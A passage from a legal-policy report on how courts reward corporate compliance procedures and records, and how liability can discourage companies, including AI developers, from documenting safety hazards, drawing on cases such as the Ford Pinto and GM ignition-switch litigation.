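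Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied how judges treated these procedures in a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to see who won. They explain that the team put the opinions of trial and appeal courts in date order and took every fiftieth case. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then read each opinion and noted how the judge had treated any of 45 kinds of structure, from anti-harassment policies to committees that decide on promotions.

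The students recorded deference when a judge used a structure as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether it worked. Some judges never raised the question. Others called a structure adequate while describing facts that showed it wasn't, or admitted its flaws and relied on it anyway. In a 1984 case, a hospital dismissed a man in what it called a reduction in force, although he was the only person to lose his job. The personnel director had told him that filing a grievance would be "useless". The appeals court still counted his failure to file one against him.

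The students classified an opinion as scrutiny even if the judge made only a minimal check. In a 1986 case, a power company said it had refused to promote a woman because its rules barred the employment of relatives and her husband worked there. She won after the judge read the rule and found that the promotion would not have broken it. The company had also ignored the rule for many men whose wives worked there, and had not mentioned it to her until she complained.

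In the trial courts, 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s deferred to at least one structure, and by 1999 the share was above 35%. No appeal court opinions deferred before 1980, but almost 30% did by the mid-1990s. Averages from the same data better show how often judges examined the structures. The average opinion deferred to 0.40 structures, found 0.22 adequate after some scrutiny, and found 0.20 inadequate. Judges who relied on or assessed a structure therefore skipped the check about half the time, which is often, but not often enough to say that they seldom looked.

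Employers were more likely to win when judges deferred to their structures. In Krieger and colleagues' main model, each structure that a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. An even chance would fall to about 25%, compared with 23% if the judge examined the structure and approved of it. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer nearly as much as one the judge had examined and approved. If the judge examined it and found it inadequate, the employee's chance would rise to almost 99%.

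These figures do not prove that deference caused the losses, because a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its policies to make the ruling look better supported. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole association, partly because the association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also persisted when they looked only at employers' requests to win intentional discrimination cases without a trial, where judges must resolve doubtful inferences in the employee's favor.

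Weak claims are another possible explanation. When an employee has little evidence of discrimination, the judge has little reason to investigate the grievance procedure, and the employer would have won without one. The team also didn't measure how well the structures worked, so the study cannot show how many of the employers who benefited had structures that worked poorly. It does show that judges often gave credit for structures without checking whether they worked, which is enough for the second premise.

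### The harassment defense

In those cases judges mostly chose to give credit, but sometimes the law requires it. A compliance defense reduces or removes liability for an organization that had specified procedures in place. The best-known American example comes from two 1998 Supreme Court rulings, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*.

An employer is normally liable when a supervisor sexually harasses an employee. Under the two rulings, it has a defence if the harassment did not lead to a dismissal, demotion or similar official act. To use that defence, it must prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided. A written policy and a complaints procedure are the natural evidence for both points.

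The Supreme Court considered more than the existence of a written policy in *Faragher* itself. Beth Ann Faragher had worked as a lifeguard for Boca Raton, which had an anti-harassment policy but had never distributed it to the beach staff. The policy also did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when making a complaint. The Court ruled that the city could not use the defense.

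Lower courts have not always been so careful. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. She pointed out that her employer's policy required her to complain to that supervisor first and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. She testified that she and several colleagues had been too frightened to use it. The judge acknowledged that the policy required complaints to go to the supervisor first, but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and decided for the employer.

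Krieger and colleagues report that judges deferred even more often in cases of intentional discrimination, where no compliance defense exists, than in harassment cases, so the defense alone cannot explain this sort of ruling. Judges cannot observe intent directly, and an orderly set of personnel rules looks like a sign that managers behaved rationally. A compliance defense at least gives the employee's lawyer a legal standard, reasonable care, to test the policy against.

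### Eleven organizations in thirty years

Federal sentencing law seems to be a strong counterexample. Since 1991, guidelines have set out how judges fine convicted organizations. The judge multiplies a base amount, which often reflects the gain or loss from the crime, by a range that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at five points, which gives a fine of one to two times the base. An effective compliance program takes off three points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8 times the base. If the base is $10 million, the program reduces the fine from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

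The reduction requires an "effective" program, which means the organization must have taken real care to prevent and detect crime, and must have promoted a culture of ethical conduct and respect for the law. According to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, a US Sentencing Commission report by Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and 11 received the reduction. The guidelines' rules on fines do not cover every crime, and exclude most environmental offenses. But even among the 2,421 organizations to which judges applied those rules, only 0.5% received the reduction.

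Only 398 organizations, about a tenth of those for which the commission had data, had any program before sentencing, so judges did not inspect thousands of programs and reject nearly all of them. More than 70% of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees. In more than half of the cases under the fine rules, judges raised the score because managers had taken part in the crime or tolerated it. For years, the involvement of senior people automatically ruled out credit for a program.

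An organization with a working program should also be less likely to appear in the sample, because it is less likely to commit a crime or be convicted of one. Still, 11 out of 398 is under 3%, which suggests that having a program was far from enough, even allowing for the organizations outside the fine rules. The judges may have had good reasons for approving the 11, but Grilli and colleagues could not say how those programs met the standard, because the reports prepared for sentencing did not describe them in enough detail. Six of the 11 organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and none had reported its own crime.

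The larger reward comes earlier and in private, when prosecutors decide whether to charge a company. Since 1999, the Justice Department has told them to consider the company's compliance program in that decision. The company is still liable for the crime, but prosecutors may postpone the prosecution or settle for promised reforms if the program is good. Under the department's guidance, they should consider whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. The department has hired former compliance officers to help them judge this.

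Prosecutors are better placed than judges to tell whether a program works or exists only on paper, because they can interview employees and demand internal data before they decide. But there is no equivalent of the discrimination study for prosecutors' decisions, so nobody outside the department knows how often a weak program has persuaded them. The sentencing figures therefore weaken the claim that these rules reward records whatever their quality, but only for the small number of organizations that reach a judge. The question remains open for large companies, which have the most elaborate programs and the best lawyers to present them.

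The figures also suggest that organizations do not respond to every legal reward. The median fine over the thirty years was $100,000. A 60% reduction would save $60,000, which would hardly pay a compliance officer for a year, and a company that does not expect to commit a crime will value the saving at much less. This may be why so many small offenders had no compliance program. In fiscal year 2021, however, 58% of sentenced organizations reported having one, compared with less than 20% in every year before 2018. The 2021 figure covers only 90 organizations, but compliance programs seem to have become common even among convicted organizations.

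### What boards bought after Van Gorkom

The market for fairness opinions, the letters in which a bank declares a merger price fair, shows more clearly how companies respond to a court. *Van Gorkom* did not require boards to buy these letters, but a letter is obvious evidence for a board that has to show it informed itself, and it can be cheap compared with the price of a merger or the cost of defending a lawsuit. The bank declares only that the price is fair, which does not mean it is the best price the company could get.

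Bowers and Latham (2004), in *Value of Fairness Opinions in US Mergers and Acquisitions, 1980-2003*, tested whether boards buy fairness opinions because they want information about a company that is hard to value or because they fear a lawsuit. Acquiring companies changed their behavior significantly after the 1985 Trans Union ruling, whether or not they were incorporated in Delaware. The results were weaker for companies being bought, which is surprising because Trans Union was one of them. Company size, share volatility and the similarity of the two businesses also influenced whether acquirers bought an opinion, so fear of liability was probably not their only motive.

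Fairness opinions became very common. *Are fairness opinions fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) found that 80% of target companies and 37% of acquirers had obtained one in the deals studied, which dated from 1994 to 2003. For targets, an opinion seems to have made no difference to the outcome of the deal. Critics would predict this, since target boards have the clearest legal reason to buy an opinion.

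Acquirers with an opinion paid a lower premium over the target's market price, and those with opinions from several advisers paid even less, possibly because the advice helped them bargain. But when the deals became public, the share prices of acquirers with an opinion did 2.3% worse than those of acquirers without one, especially when the premium was high. Kisgen and colleagues conclude that investors were skeptical of these deals.

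Investors may have been reacting to the kind of deal for which a board wants protection, rather than to the letter. A board with doubts about a purchase is more likely to pay for reassurance. In a doctoral thesis on mergers between 1996 and 2011, Liu (2015) tried to correct for this and found that opinions did not harm shareholders and benefited both sides. Such corrections depend on assumptions about why boards buy opinions, so the thesis does not settle the matter, but it makes the share-price result much weaker evidence that opinions are worthless.

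Shaffer (2019), in *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, examined the calculations behind the letters. Bankers usually estimate a company's value by forecasting its future cash and reducing each year's amount by a discount rate, because money is worth less today if it will arrive later or is less certain to arrive. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the rate. If a company will produce $7 million next year and 3% more each year after that, it is worth $7 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or $100 million, at a discount rate of 10%. At 10.1%, it is worth about $98.6 million. A banker who wants a low offer to look fair can raise the rate slightly, and few directors would notice.

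The bankers in Shaffer's sample of deals from 2006 to 2016 did this to some extent. When the buyer's premium was five percentage points lower, they raised the discount rate by 0.1 points on average, which lowered their valuation by about 1.5 points. Their valuations therefore moved about 30% of the way toward the agreed price.

The valuations also contained information. In a small group of deals that unexpectedly collapsed, usually because of regulators, target companies with higher valuations later earned better returns than those with lower ones, even after Shaffer allowed for the premium their shareholders had lost. Shaffer concludes that the valuations can help directors but that nobody should take a particular one at face value. A board that pays for such a letter because it fears a lawsuit may therefore learn something from it, if someone reads the calculations and questions the discount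 rate.

### Does procedure improve decisions?

Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) makes the broadest version of this criticism. She observed that American law reduces liability for organizations with internal compliance structures, in fields as different as environmental law, securities and health care, on the assumption that these structures prevent wrongdoing. She found little evidence that they do and growing evidence that many are just for show. If so, the law would punish misconduct too lightly and encourage companies to spend money on programs that achieve little.

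Krawiec's case rested partly on research on corporate ethics codes and compliance programs, which had often found no evidence that companies with them broke the law less. Such comparisons can make programs look less effective than they are, because a company may adopt one after getting into trouble, and a program that works will uncover violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden. But the burden of proof should fall on those who want the law to reward these codes and programs, and in 2003 they had little evidence.

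According to Krieger and colleagues, many of the most common measures against workplace discrimination, such as diversity training and networking programs for minorities, do little for the people they are meant to help and may even hurt them. Agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for promoting women and minorities do increase their numbers in management. An employer must answer for the result under such an agreement, but it can usually satisfy everyone about training by showing that employees attended.

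Psychologists have approached the question differently, by telling people before they make a judgment that they will have to justify it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. They have to know about it before they form an opinion, because people who commit to a position first mostly look for arguments to defend it. Their audience should be well informed and interested in accuracy, and should care about how they reached the judgment rather than which answer they chose. It also helps if they do not know the audience's view, because people who do tend to adopt it.

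Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had participants choose a product to support, told them it was doing badly, and let them decide how much more to spend on it. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision put less new money into the product than those who expected to be judged on the result.

*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), a much longer study by Welton Chang and colleagues, reached a different result. It randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who were not. But those judged on accuracy beat those judged on reasoning, and their lead grew over time. Those judged on reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, which made the people who read their explanations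 more accurate.

The two results are compatible. Forecasters in a tournament find out within weeks or months whether they were right, so judging them by accuracy rewards skill. A board that declines a safeguard against a 5% risk will probably see no accident, and would learn almost nothing about its judgment from that. Judging by accuracy is the better method in tournaments, but it is hardly possible for rare disasters, where judging people by their reasoning may be the best anyone can do.

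Lerner and Tetlock's conditions only partly fit a boardroom. Directors know in advance that a court may examine their process, and that the court cares more about how they decided than what they chose. But their lawyers have told them fairly precisely what the court will want to see, and the judge is not an expert in their business. The conditions fit worst when a manager settles on an answer and then commissions a study to support it. The minutes and reports can look much the same whether there was a real inquiry or one that came after the decision.

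### The case for procedure

Lynn Stout's *In Praise of Procedure* (2002) is the best-known defense of the emphasis on process. Directors have little financial reason to be careful, since they usually own a small part of the company and are very unlikely to pay damages. Stout reasoned that those who do their job well must do so largely because they want to behave responsibly. Experiments show that many people will make sacrifices to help others, but that fewer do as the sacrifice grows, and that instructions and social expectations make a large difference. A rule that directors should attend, read and discuss takes little effort to follow and makes clear what a responsible director does. She thought that once directors are at the meeting with the papers in front of them, most will try to reach a good decision.

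Miller, in *Wrongful Omissions by Corporate Directors*, makes the related argument that useful information is usually so cheap compared with the decision at stake that shareholders lose little if a nervous board gathers too much of it. For example, Trans Union's own finance staff or its bankers could have valued the company in a couple of days. Miller also sees good process as a proxy for good substance, since informed directors without conflicts probably reach about as good a decision as anyone could have.

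Stout's account is plausible for a board like Trans Union's, which might well have asked a sensible question if it had received a valuation the day before. It is less persuasive when directors hand the procedure to specialists. A board that buys a fairness opinion has taken the easy procedural step, but the bank has done the thinking, so the directors' conscience has little chance to affect the decision. Miller's proxy has a similar weakness. Process is a good sign of substance when directors follow it because they want to decide well. But the more the law rewards process for its own sake, the more boards will adopt it for the reward, and the less it will indicate about their decisions.

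Courts do sometimes check the quality of the analysis behind a record, which strengthens both arguments. In 2011 the Court of Chancery ruled on the copper producer Southern Peru's purchase of a mining company from its own controlling shareholder. A committee of independent directors had approved the price with advice from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The judge went through the bank's analyses and concluded that the committee had rationalized a price that the bank's early work did not support. With interest, the judgment came to about $2 billion. Shaffer found that bankers' bias in choosing discount rates later declined, and thinks the court's criticism of Goldman's work was the likely reason.

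The court could examine the price because the conflict of interest took the case outside the business judgment rule. But the bankers who became more careful would have worked on many deals without a controlling shareholder. A few rulings that test the quality of a record can apparently improve records elsewhere, as long as the people writing those records cannot be sure which ones a judge will read closely.

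Even when a court looks past form and finds a process unfair, the defendants may owe no damages. In the 2013 *Trados* case, the preferred shareholders, who had first claim on the sale price, effectively controlled the company. They took $52.2 million from the sale and managers took $7.8 million, which left nothing for the common shareholders. The court found the process unfair but awarded no damages, because it calculated that the common shares had been worth nothing anyway. *Substance and Process in Corporate Law* (An, 2024) argues that the court got this wrong, since shares in a struggling company have some value as long as it might recover. It also argues that several recent rulings approved sales whose process was arguably flawed, and that courts underestimate how hard it is to assess process without assessing substance.

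That last point helps explain why judges so often just count meetings or note that a bank wrote a letter. To decide whether a board's inquiry was good enough, a judge needs some idea of what a better one would have found, and working that out requires the analysis that the focus on process was supposed to avoid.

A record that nobody reads closely at the time can still be checked later. Shaffer could measure the bankers' bias only because they had put their discount rates in writing and shareholders had received the valuations. The power company lost its discrimination case because the judge could compare its written rule with what it had done for other employees. The minutes of Kandi's audit committee showed how rarely it met. A poor record can therefore be more useful to other people than to its author, but only if they can obtain it and it contains enough reasoning to check. Minutes that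 record only that directors "discussed" a risk, for example, contain no reasoning to check.

### Where the charge holds

Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when the law required them to rule on something they could not observe, and when the person suing had little power. The same pattern largely explains which of the doctrines in this report can be criticized for rewarding records whatever their quality.

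The duty of oversight comes closest to rewarding records whatever their quality. Shareholders have to prove what directors knew, which they can rarely observe, and bad faith is very hard to infer when a committee has a schedule and regular reports. Courts do apply a minimum, as they did in the case against Kandi's directors, but once a board meets it, they seldom consider whether anyone asked a difficult question. The lawsuits provide almost no evidence on whether the committees improve safety.

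Under the business judgment rule, courts also give boards credit for following a process and rarely examine it closely, and boards have responded by buying fairness opinions. The evidence that these opinions are useless is mixed at best. Directors also gain less from a good record than critics tend to assume. Exculpation clauses already protect most of them from paying damages for careless decisions, so the record mainly helps them end a lawsuit early.

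The scrutiny a compliance defense receives depends on who applies it. Judges in discrimination cases often accepted a policy without examining it. The sentencing guidelines require a program that works, and judges have hardly ever given credit for having one. The scrutiny of pension trustees is somewhere between the two, since a court will study their investigation in detail but may defer to their conclusion.

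The criticism that these rules reward records whatever their quality is weakest in negligence cases. Jurors give weight to evidence of care, but they can also hear an engineer explain what a proper study would have found, and they judge the company's choice as well as its paperwork. A worthless study might therefore help the plaintiff.

How much harm a lax doctrine does depends on what else gives a company reason to investigate. A company that would bear the whole loss from an accident should order the $200,000 review of the safeguard even if a one-page memo would protect its directors equally well in court. But if neighbors would bear so much of the loss that the company would decline the safeguard even at a 5% risk, the review could not change its decision. The company would then have no business reason to pay for the review, and the memo would be enough to protect its directors. It would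 have reason to find out the true risk only if a negligence verdict could make it pay for the neighbors' losses too.

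## When safety records are used against the company

The threat of a negligence verdict can also discourage a company from finding out the true risk, because injured people can use what it learns. Suppose the company orders the careful review, reads that the chance of an accident is 5%, and still declines the $8 million safeguard. After the accident, the company's own report helps the neighbors prove that the danger was real and that the safeguard would have prevented their injuries. They no longer need an engineer to reconstruct what a proper review would have found. The report also proves that managers knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. These are added to compensation to punish outrageous conduct, such as consciously disregarding a known danger.

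### The Ford Pinto

On May 28, 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car braked but hit it from behind at roughly 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the lower figure in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (Tamura, 1981).

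Much of the evidence came from Ford's own safety work. The Pinto's styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. When Ford ran test cars into barriers at 21 miles per hour, the tank tore open. According to the opinion, changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision like Grimshaw's. Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew all this and went ahead to save money. His successor admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command. Tamura concluded that the jury could find "conscious disregard" of the probability that people would be hurt.

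Ford lost partly because it sold the Pinto unchanged after the car failed its tests, when the industry's standard of care was to redesign and retest. A manufacturer that had never run the tests might also have been negligent, but Grimshaw would have found it much harder to prove that its managers knew of the danger.

Under California law, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if its management bears some responsibility, for example because a manager approved it. So it mattered that the test results had reached vice presidents. The reporting lines that protect directors from an oversight claim can hurt the company when an injured person sues. Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains that California has since made punitive damages harder to win by requiring clear and convincing evidence, a standard Tamura had declined to impose.

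Popular accounts of the Pinto focus on a different document. In a memo on fuel-tank fires, Ford valued each death at $200,000 and compared $49.6 million in safety benefits with $137.5 million in costs, or $11 per vehicle. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected these accounts in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered American cars in general and did not consider what Ford might owe in lawsuits, according to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of the article. Ford wrote the memo for regulators and used the regulators' value for a life, according to the trade publication WardsAuto.

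In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) disagrees on the last point and traces the $200,000 figure to typical court awards. He also writes that lawyers used the memo in court to make Ford look callous. But Tamura's account of what managers knew relies on the crash tests, Copp's testimony and two other reports, one of which discussed the savings from delaying the repairs. The case is therefore better evidence that juries punish companies for ignoring failed tests than that they punish them for weighing costs against lives.

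### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

The economist W. Kip Viscusi believes that juries punish companies for weighing the cost of safety measures against the lives they would save. One of his examples is a 1999 verdict against General Motors (GM), in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. In 1973, an engineer named Edward Ivey had calculated for GM that preventing all deaths from fuel fires would be worth $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said that moving the Malibu's tank would have cost $8.59 per car. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

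But Ivey had valued each life at only $200,000. Viscusi recalculates the benefit as $77 per car using $7 million per life, a value that economists' estimates supported by the time of the trial. By that measure GM should have moved the tank, so it is unclear from the verdict whether the jurors objected to the analysis or to a bad decision.

*Corporate risk analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) describes an experiment in which 489 people eligible for jury service each read one of several versions of a case against a carmaker. In the main versions, the company had declined to spend $40 million, or $400 per car, on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed its designs. Participants read standard legal instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi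 tested two more versions in a follow-up with 206 people, reported in *Punitive Damages* (2002).

| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the compensation figure | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the government's figure | No lower | $10 million |
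| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis presented as part of a program that had improved safety elsewhere (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The third row is the most troubling. At $3 million per life, preventing ten deaths was worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost, so the company had a good defense under Hand's formula. Yet participants awarded ten times as much as they did against a company that had made no calculation. Viscusi suspects that the higher value of life served as an anchor, a starting figure that people felt their award should exceed. In the last row, the company explained that similar studies had led to stronger doors and other improvements and that it had chosen changes that might save more lives for less money. This explanation brought the median award back to $1 million.

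Viscusi partly blames hindsight bias. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replies that all the participants knew about the deaths, so hindsight does not easily explain why their awards differed. They may have thought it wrong to trade lives for money, which would be a disagreement with economists about values rather than an error of reasoning. MacCoun also warns that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. The participants answered alone, without deliberating as a real jury would.

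As the first row shows, most participants wanted to punish a company that had done no analysis, so keeping no record would not have spared it. The analysis mainly affected the size of the award. None of these versions described a company that studied a hazard and fixed it in time. Viscusi ran both experiments, and the second tested new versions of the case without repeating the first, so they are modest evidence of how real juries behave.

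Judges might be more sympathetic to such calculations. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found state judges less prone than jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk. But in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticized earlier research by Viscusi and a colleague. According to MacCoun, Lempert argued that judges and jurors showed about the same hindsight bias once differences in how the researchers had tested them were taken into account.

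### General Motors and the word "safety"

In 2014 GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. The company linked 13 deaths to the defect, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, testified that the company had estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million. GM did not report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) until February 2014, and paid the maximum fine, $35 million, for the delay.

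GM's board commissioned an inquiry from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor. His report described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan nobody intended to carry out, and the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show who was responsible. Some employees told investigators that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to.

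The settlement with NHTSA made public a confidential GM memo on words that staff should avoid in reports and presentations. The list included lurid terms such as "deathtrap", "powder keg" and "Titanic", but also words that staff used in their ordinary work, such as "defect", "dangerous", "serious" and "safety". GM wanted "engineering results, facts, and judgments". This is partly good advice, since colleagues learn more from the force needed to turn a switch than from the word "deathtrap". But it is hard to warn anyone about a safety defect without using the word "safety" or "defect", and GM officials classified the ignition switch as a matter of "convenience".

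Viscusi thinks verdicts like the one over the Malibu taught carmakers to stop analyzing safety in writing. He found no sign in the 315-page Valukas report that GM had ever weighed the risk of the switch against the cost of replacing it. At the Department of Transportation's value of $9.1 million per life, preventing 13 deaths would have been worth $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. That calculation uses deaths that GM could not have counted in 2007, but it suggests an honest study might well have favored a recall.

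His explanation is plausible, though he acknowledges that nobody has shown that GM's fear of lawsuits affected its safety culture. Employees have other reasons to avoid responsibility for an expensive problem, and the nod and the salute would help them do so even if nobody ever sued.

### When a record costs more than it saves

A small model shows how a record can help a company defend itself and still cost it money. The figures are only an illustration. There is a 10% chance that injured people will sue, and compensation would be $100 million. If the company has no written hazard analysis, the plaintiffs win 40% of the time, so its expected cost is

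0.10 × 0.40 × $100 million = $4 million.

With an analysis, the company can show that it took some care, and the plaintiffs win only 30% of the time. But they can also use the analysis to show what managers knew, so each win carries a 20% chance of $300 million in punitive damages. That adds an average of $60 million to each loss in court, and the expected cost becomes

0.10 × 0.30 × $160 million = $4.8 million.

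The company is $800,000 worse off for having kept the record. It would be better off with the record only if the chance of punitive damages after a loss were below about 11%.

The model assumes that a company without a record never pays punitive damages, although most of Viscusi's participants wanted to punish one. If 7% of the cases it lost brought the same $300 million in punitive damages, its expected cost would be $4.84 million, and keeping the record would be slightly cheaper. The model also assumes that the analysis does not make the product safer. If the analysis led to repairs that cut the chance of a suit from 10% to 8%, the expected cost with a record would fall to $3.84 million, not counting the repairs. A company therefore has the most to gain from skipping the analysis when it does not expect to act on the results.

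### Choosing not to know

Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) makes a related argument about chemicals. A plaintiff with cancer has to prove that a particular product caused it, which usually takes scientific studies, and the manufacturer is often best placed to do them. If the manufacturer never tests the product, the plaintiff may be unable to prove the case. The duty to test in *Borel*, the asbestos case, only partly solves this problem, because the missing tests might have been the best evidence that the product caused the harm.

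*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) extends the argument to AI developers. Companies have commercial reasons not to look for dangers, because bad findings frighten customers and attract scrutiny. Lawsuits give them another reason, because the research a company can use to prove it took care also gives plaintiffs evidence of causation and of what the company knew.

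Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so what managers knew should matter less. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would be a partial solution at best, because evidence of culpability would still encourage jurors to award punitive damages and larger sums for pain and suffering. The Pinto case supports this view. Grimshaw's claims included strict liability, and Tamura held that punitive damages were available for it. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation for the remaining losses might be too small to make companies careful.

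Strict liability might even make the problem worse, because the plaintiff's case would depend more heavily on proving causation. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a company faces a 10% chance of a $100 million suit. Plaintiffs can prove causation 40% of the time if the company has not tested its product and 70% of the time if it has. Under strict liability they need to prove little else, so testing raises the expected cost from $4 million to $7 million. Under negligence they must also prove carelessness. If jurors find carelessness 80% of the time when the company has not tested and 40% when it has, testing lowers the expected cost from $3.2 million to $2.8 million.

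Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish an AI model for anyone to download or keep it on servers that log how people use it. Publishing makes a later cyberattack harder to trace to the model, which helps the developer under either rule. But under negligence, the developer also risks being found careless for publishing the model.

The argument is persuasive about evidence of causation, but it leaves out that strict liability can also encourage research. A company that must pay for every provable injury has a strong reason to prevent injuries, and it usually has to study its product to do so. Strict liability discourages research mainly when injuries are hard to trace without the company's help, as with slow diseases, rather than after events such as plant explosions, where the source is usually obvious.

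### Protecting candor and penalizing ignorance

Companies often ask lawyers to direct sensitive investigations because American law lets clients withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. This privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so engineers may still have to testify about what their tests showed. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary engineering report does not protect it either. A company that uses a privileged analysis to prove it was careful will generally lose the privilege, so it cannot show jurors only the helpful parts. Keeping the document confidential may also prevent people who could fix the problem from seeing it.

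Some companies have asked courts for a broader privilege covering candid self-criticism, with little success. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have good reasons to carry them out even without the privilege.

Legislatures and regulators have protected some kinds of safety reporting. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to a NASA program that removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. A 2005 federal law keeps many analyses that hospitals share with patient-safety organizations out of lawsuits, though patients can still obtain their medical records. Another federal law stops accident victims from using certain surveys of dangerous roads against the states that compiled them.

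These protections make it safer to be candid, but they can deprive injured people of evidence. They also reduce what the public learns from lawsuits, which Ramakrishnan thinks have probably helped to reveal dangerous products. The aviation program avoids much of this harm because its main purpose is to spread information about hazards. A privilege is harder to justify if it lets a company analyze a danger in private and do nothing about it.

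Viscusi proposes to protect analyses that use the government's methods and its value for a life. If such an analysis showed that a precaution cost more than it was worth, the company could present the analysis in court, but plaintiffs could not introduce it on their own. If the analysis showed that the precaution was worthwhile and the company still declined to take it, the analysis would not be protected.

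This would reward companies for valuing lives properly, but not for estimating risks accurately. It would protect the memo that put the chance of an accident at 2%, because that estimate made the $8 million safeguard look too expensive, but it would not protect the careful review that found 5%. A company that did not want to buy the safeguard would have good reason to skip the review. Viscusi's stronger version, in which a government agency reviews and approves the analyses, would address this problem better if the agency checked the probabilities as well as the method.

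The alternative is to penalize companies more heavily for failing to learn about hazards. Regulators in many industries can require companies to test products and report hazards, which offsets some of the pressure from lawsuits. But the rules have to apply before a company admits a problem. Carmakers had to tell NHTSA about a defect within five days of determining that it affected safety, so a company that classified a faulty switch as a convenience issue could put off the deadline. Viscusi also considers the $35 million limit on fines far too low. He calculates that if GM had only a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a fine of $1.18 billion would have been appropriate for 13 deaths.

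Courts can also make it easier to sue companies that failed to investigate. Margaret Berger, a law professor, argued in 1997 that people exposed to a toxic substance should not have to prove that it can cause their disease if the manufacturer failed to develop and share information about its risks. Courts have not gone that far, but Ramakrishnan points out that they often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. In 1998, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

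In the first model above, the record costs the company $800,000 on average. The company has a 10% chance of being sued, so a fine of just over $8 million on any sued company without a hazard analysis would make it more expensive, on average, not to have one. But a company could avoid the fine with a worthless analysis, so someone would still have to judge the analysis's quality.

### What is safest to write down

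The pressures to keep records and to avoid them conflict only in some cases. When a board values a merger or an executive's severance pay, shareholders are the people most likely to sue, and a detailed record usually helps the directors. But a safety decision can lead to suits from both shareholders and injured strangers. Directors want proof that they paid attention, while the company's trial lawyers do not want a document showing that managers calculated the danger and accepted it.

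Minutes can satisfy both by recording the process without the reasoning. They might show that the directors received a report on accident risks, questioned managers about it and discussed further safeguards. This would help the directors against an oversight claim, but the neighbors would learn almost nothing from it, because it would leave out the 5% estimate, the $15 million expected loss and the reason for declining the safeguard.

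A detailed safety record is much safer for a company that fixes the dangers it finds, because the record is then evidence of oversight for a Delaware judge and of reasonable care for a jury. Companies therefore have good reason to keep thorough records of the dangers they remove and to write as little as possible about the ones they decide not to fix.

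## How the corporate rules apply to the boards of AI developers

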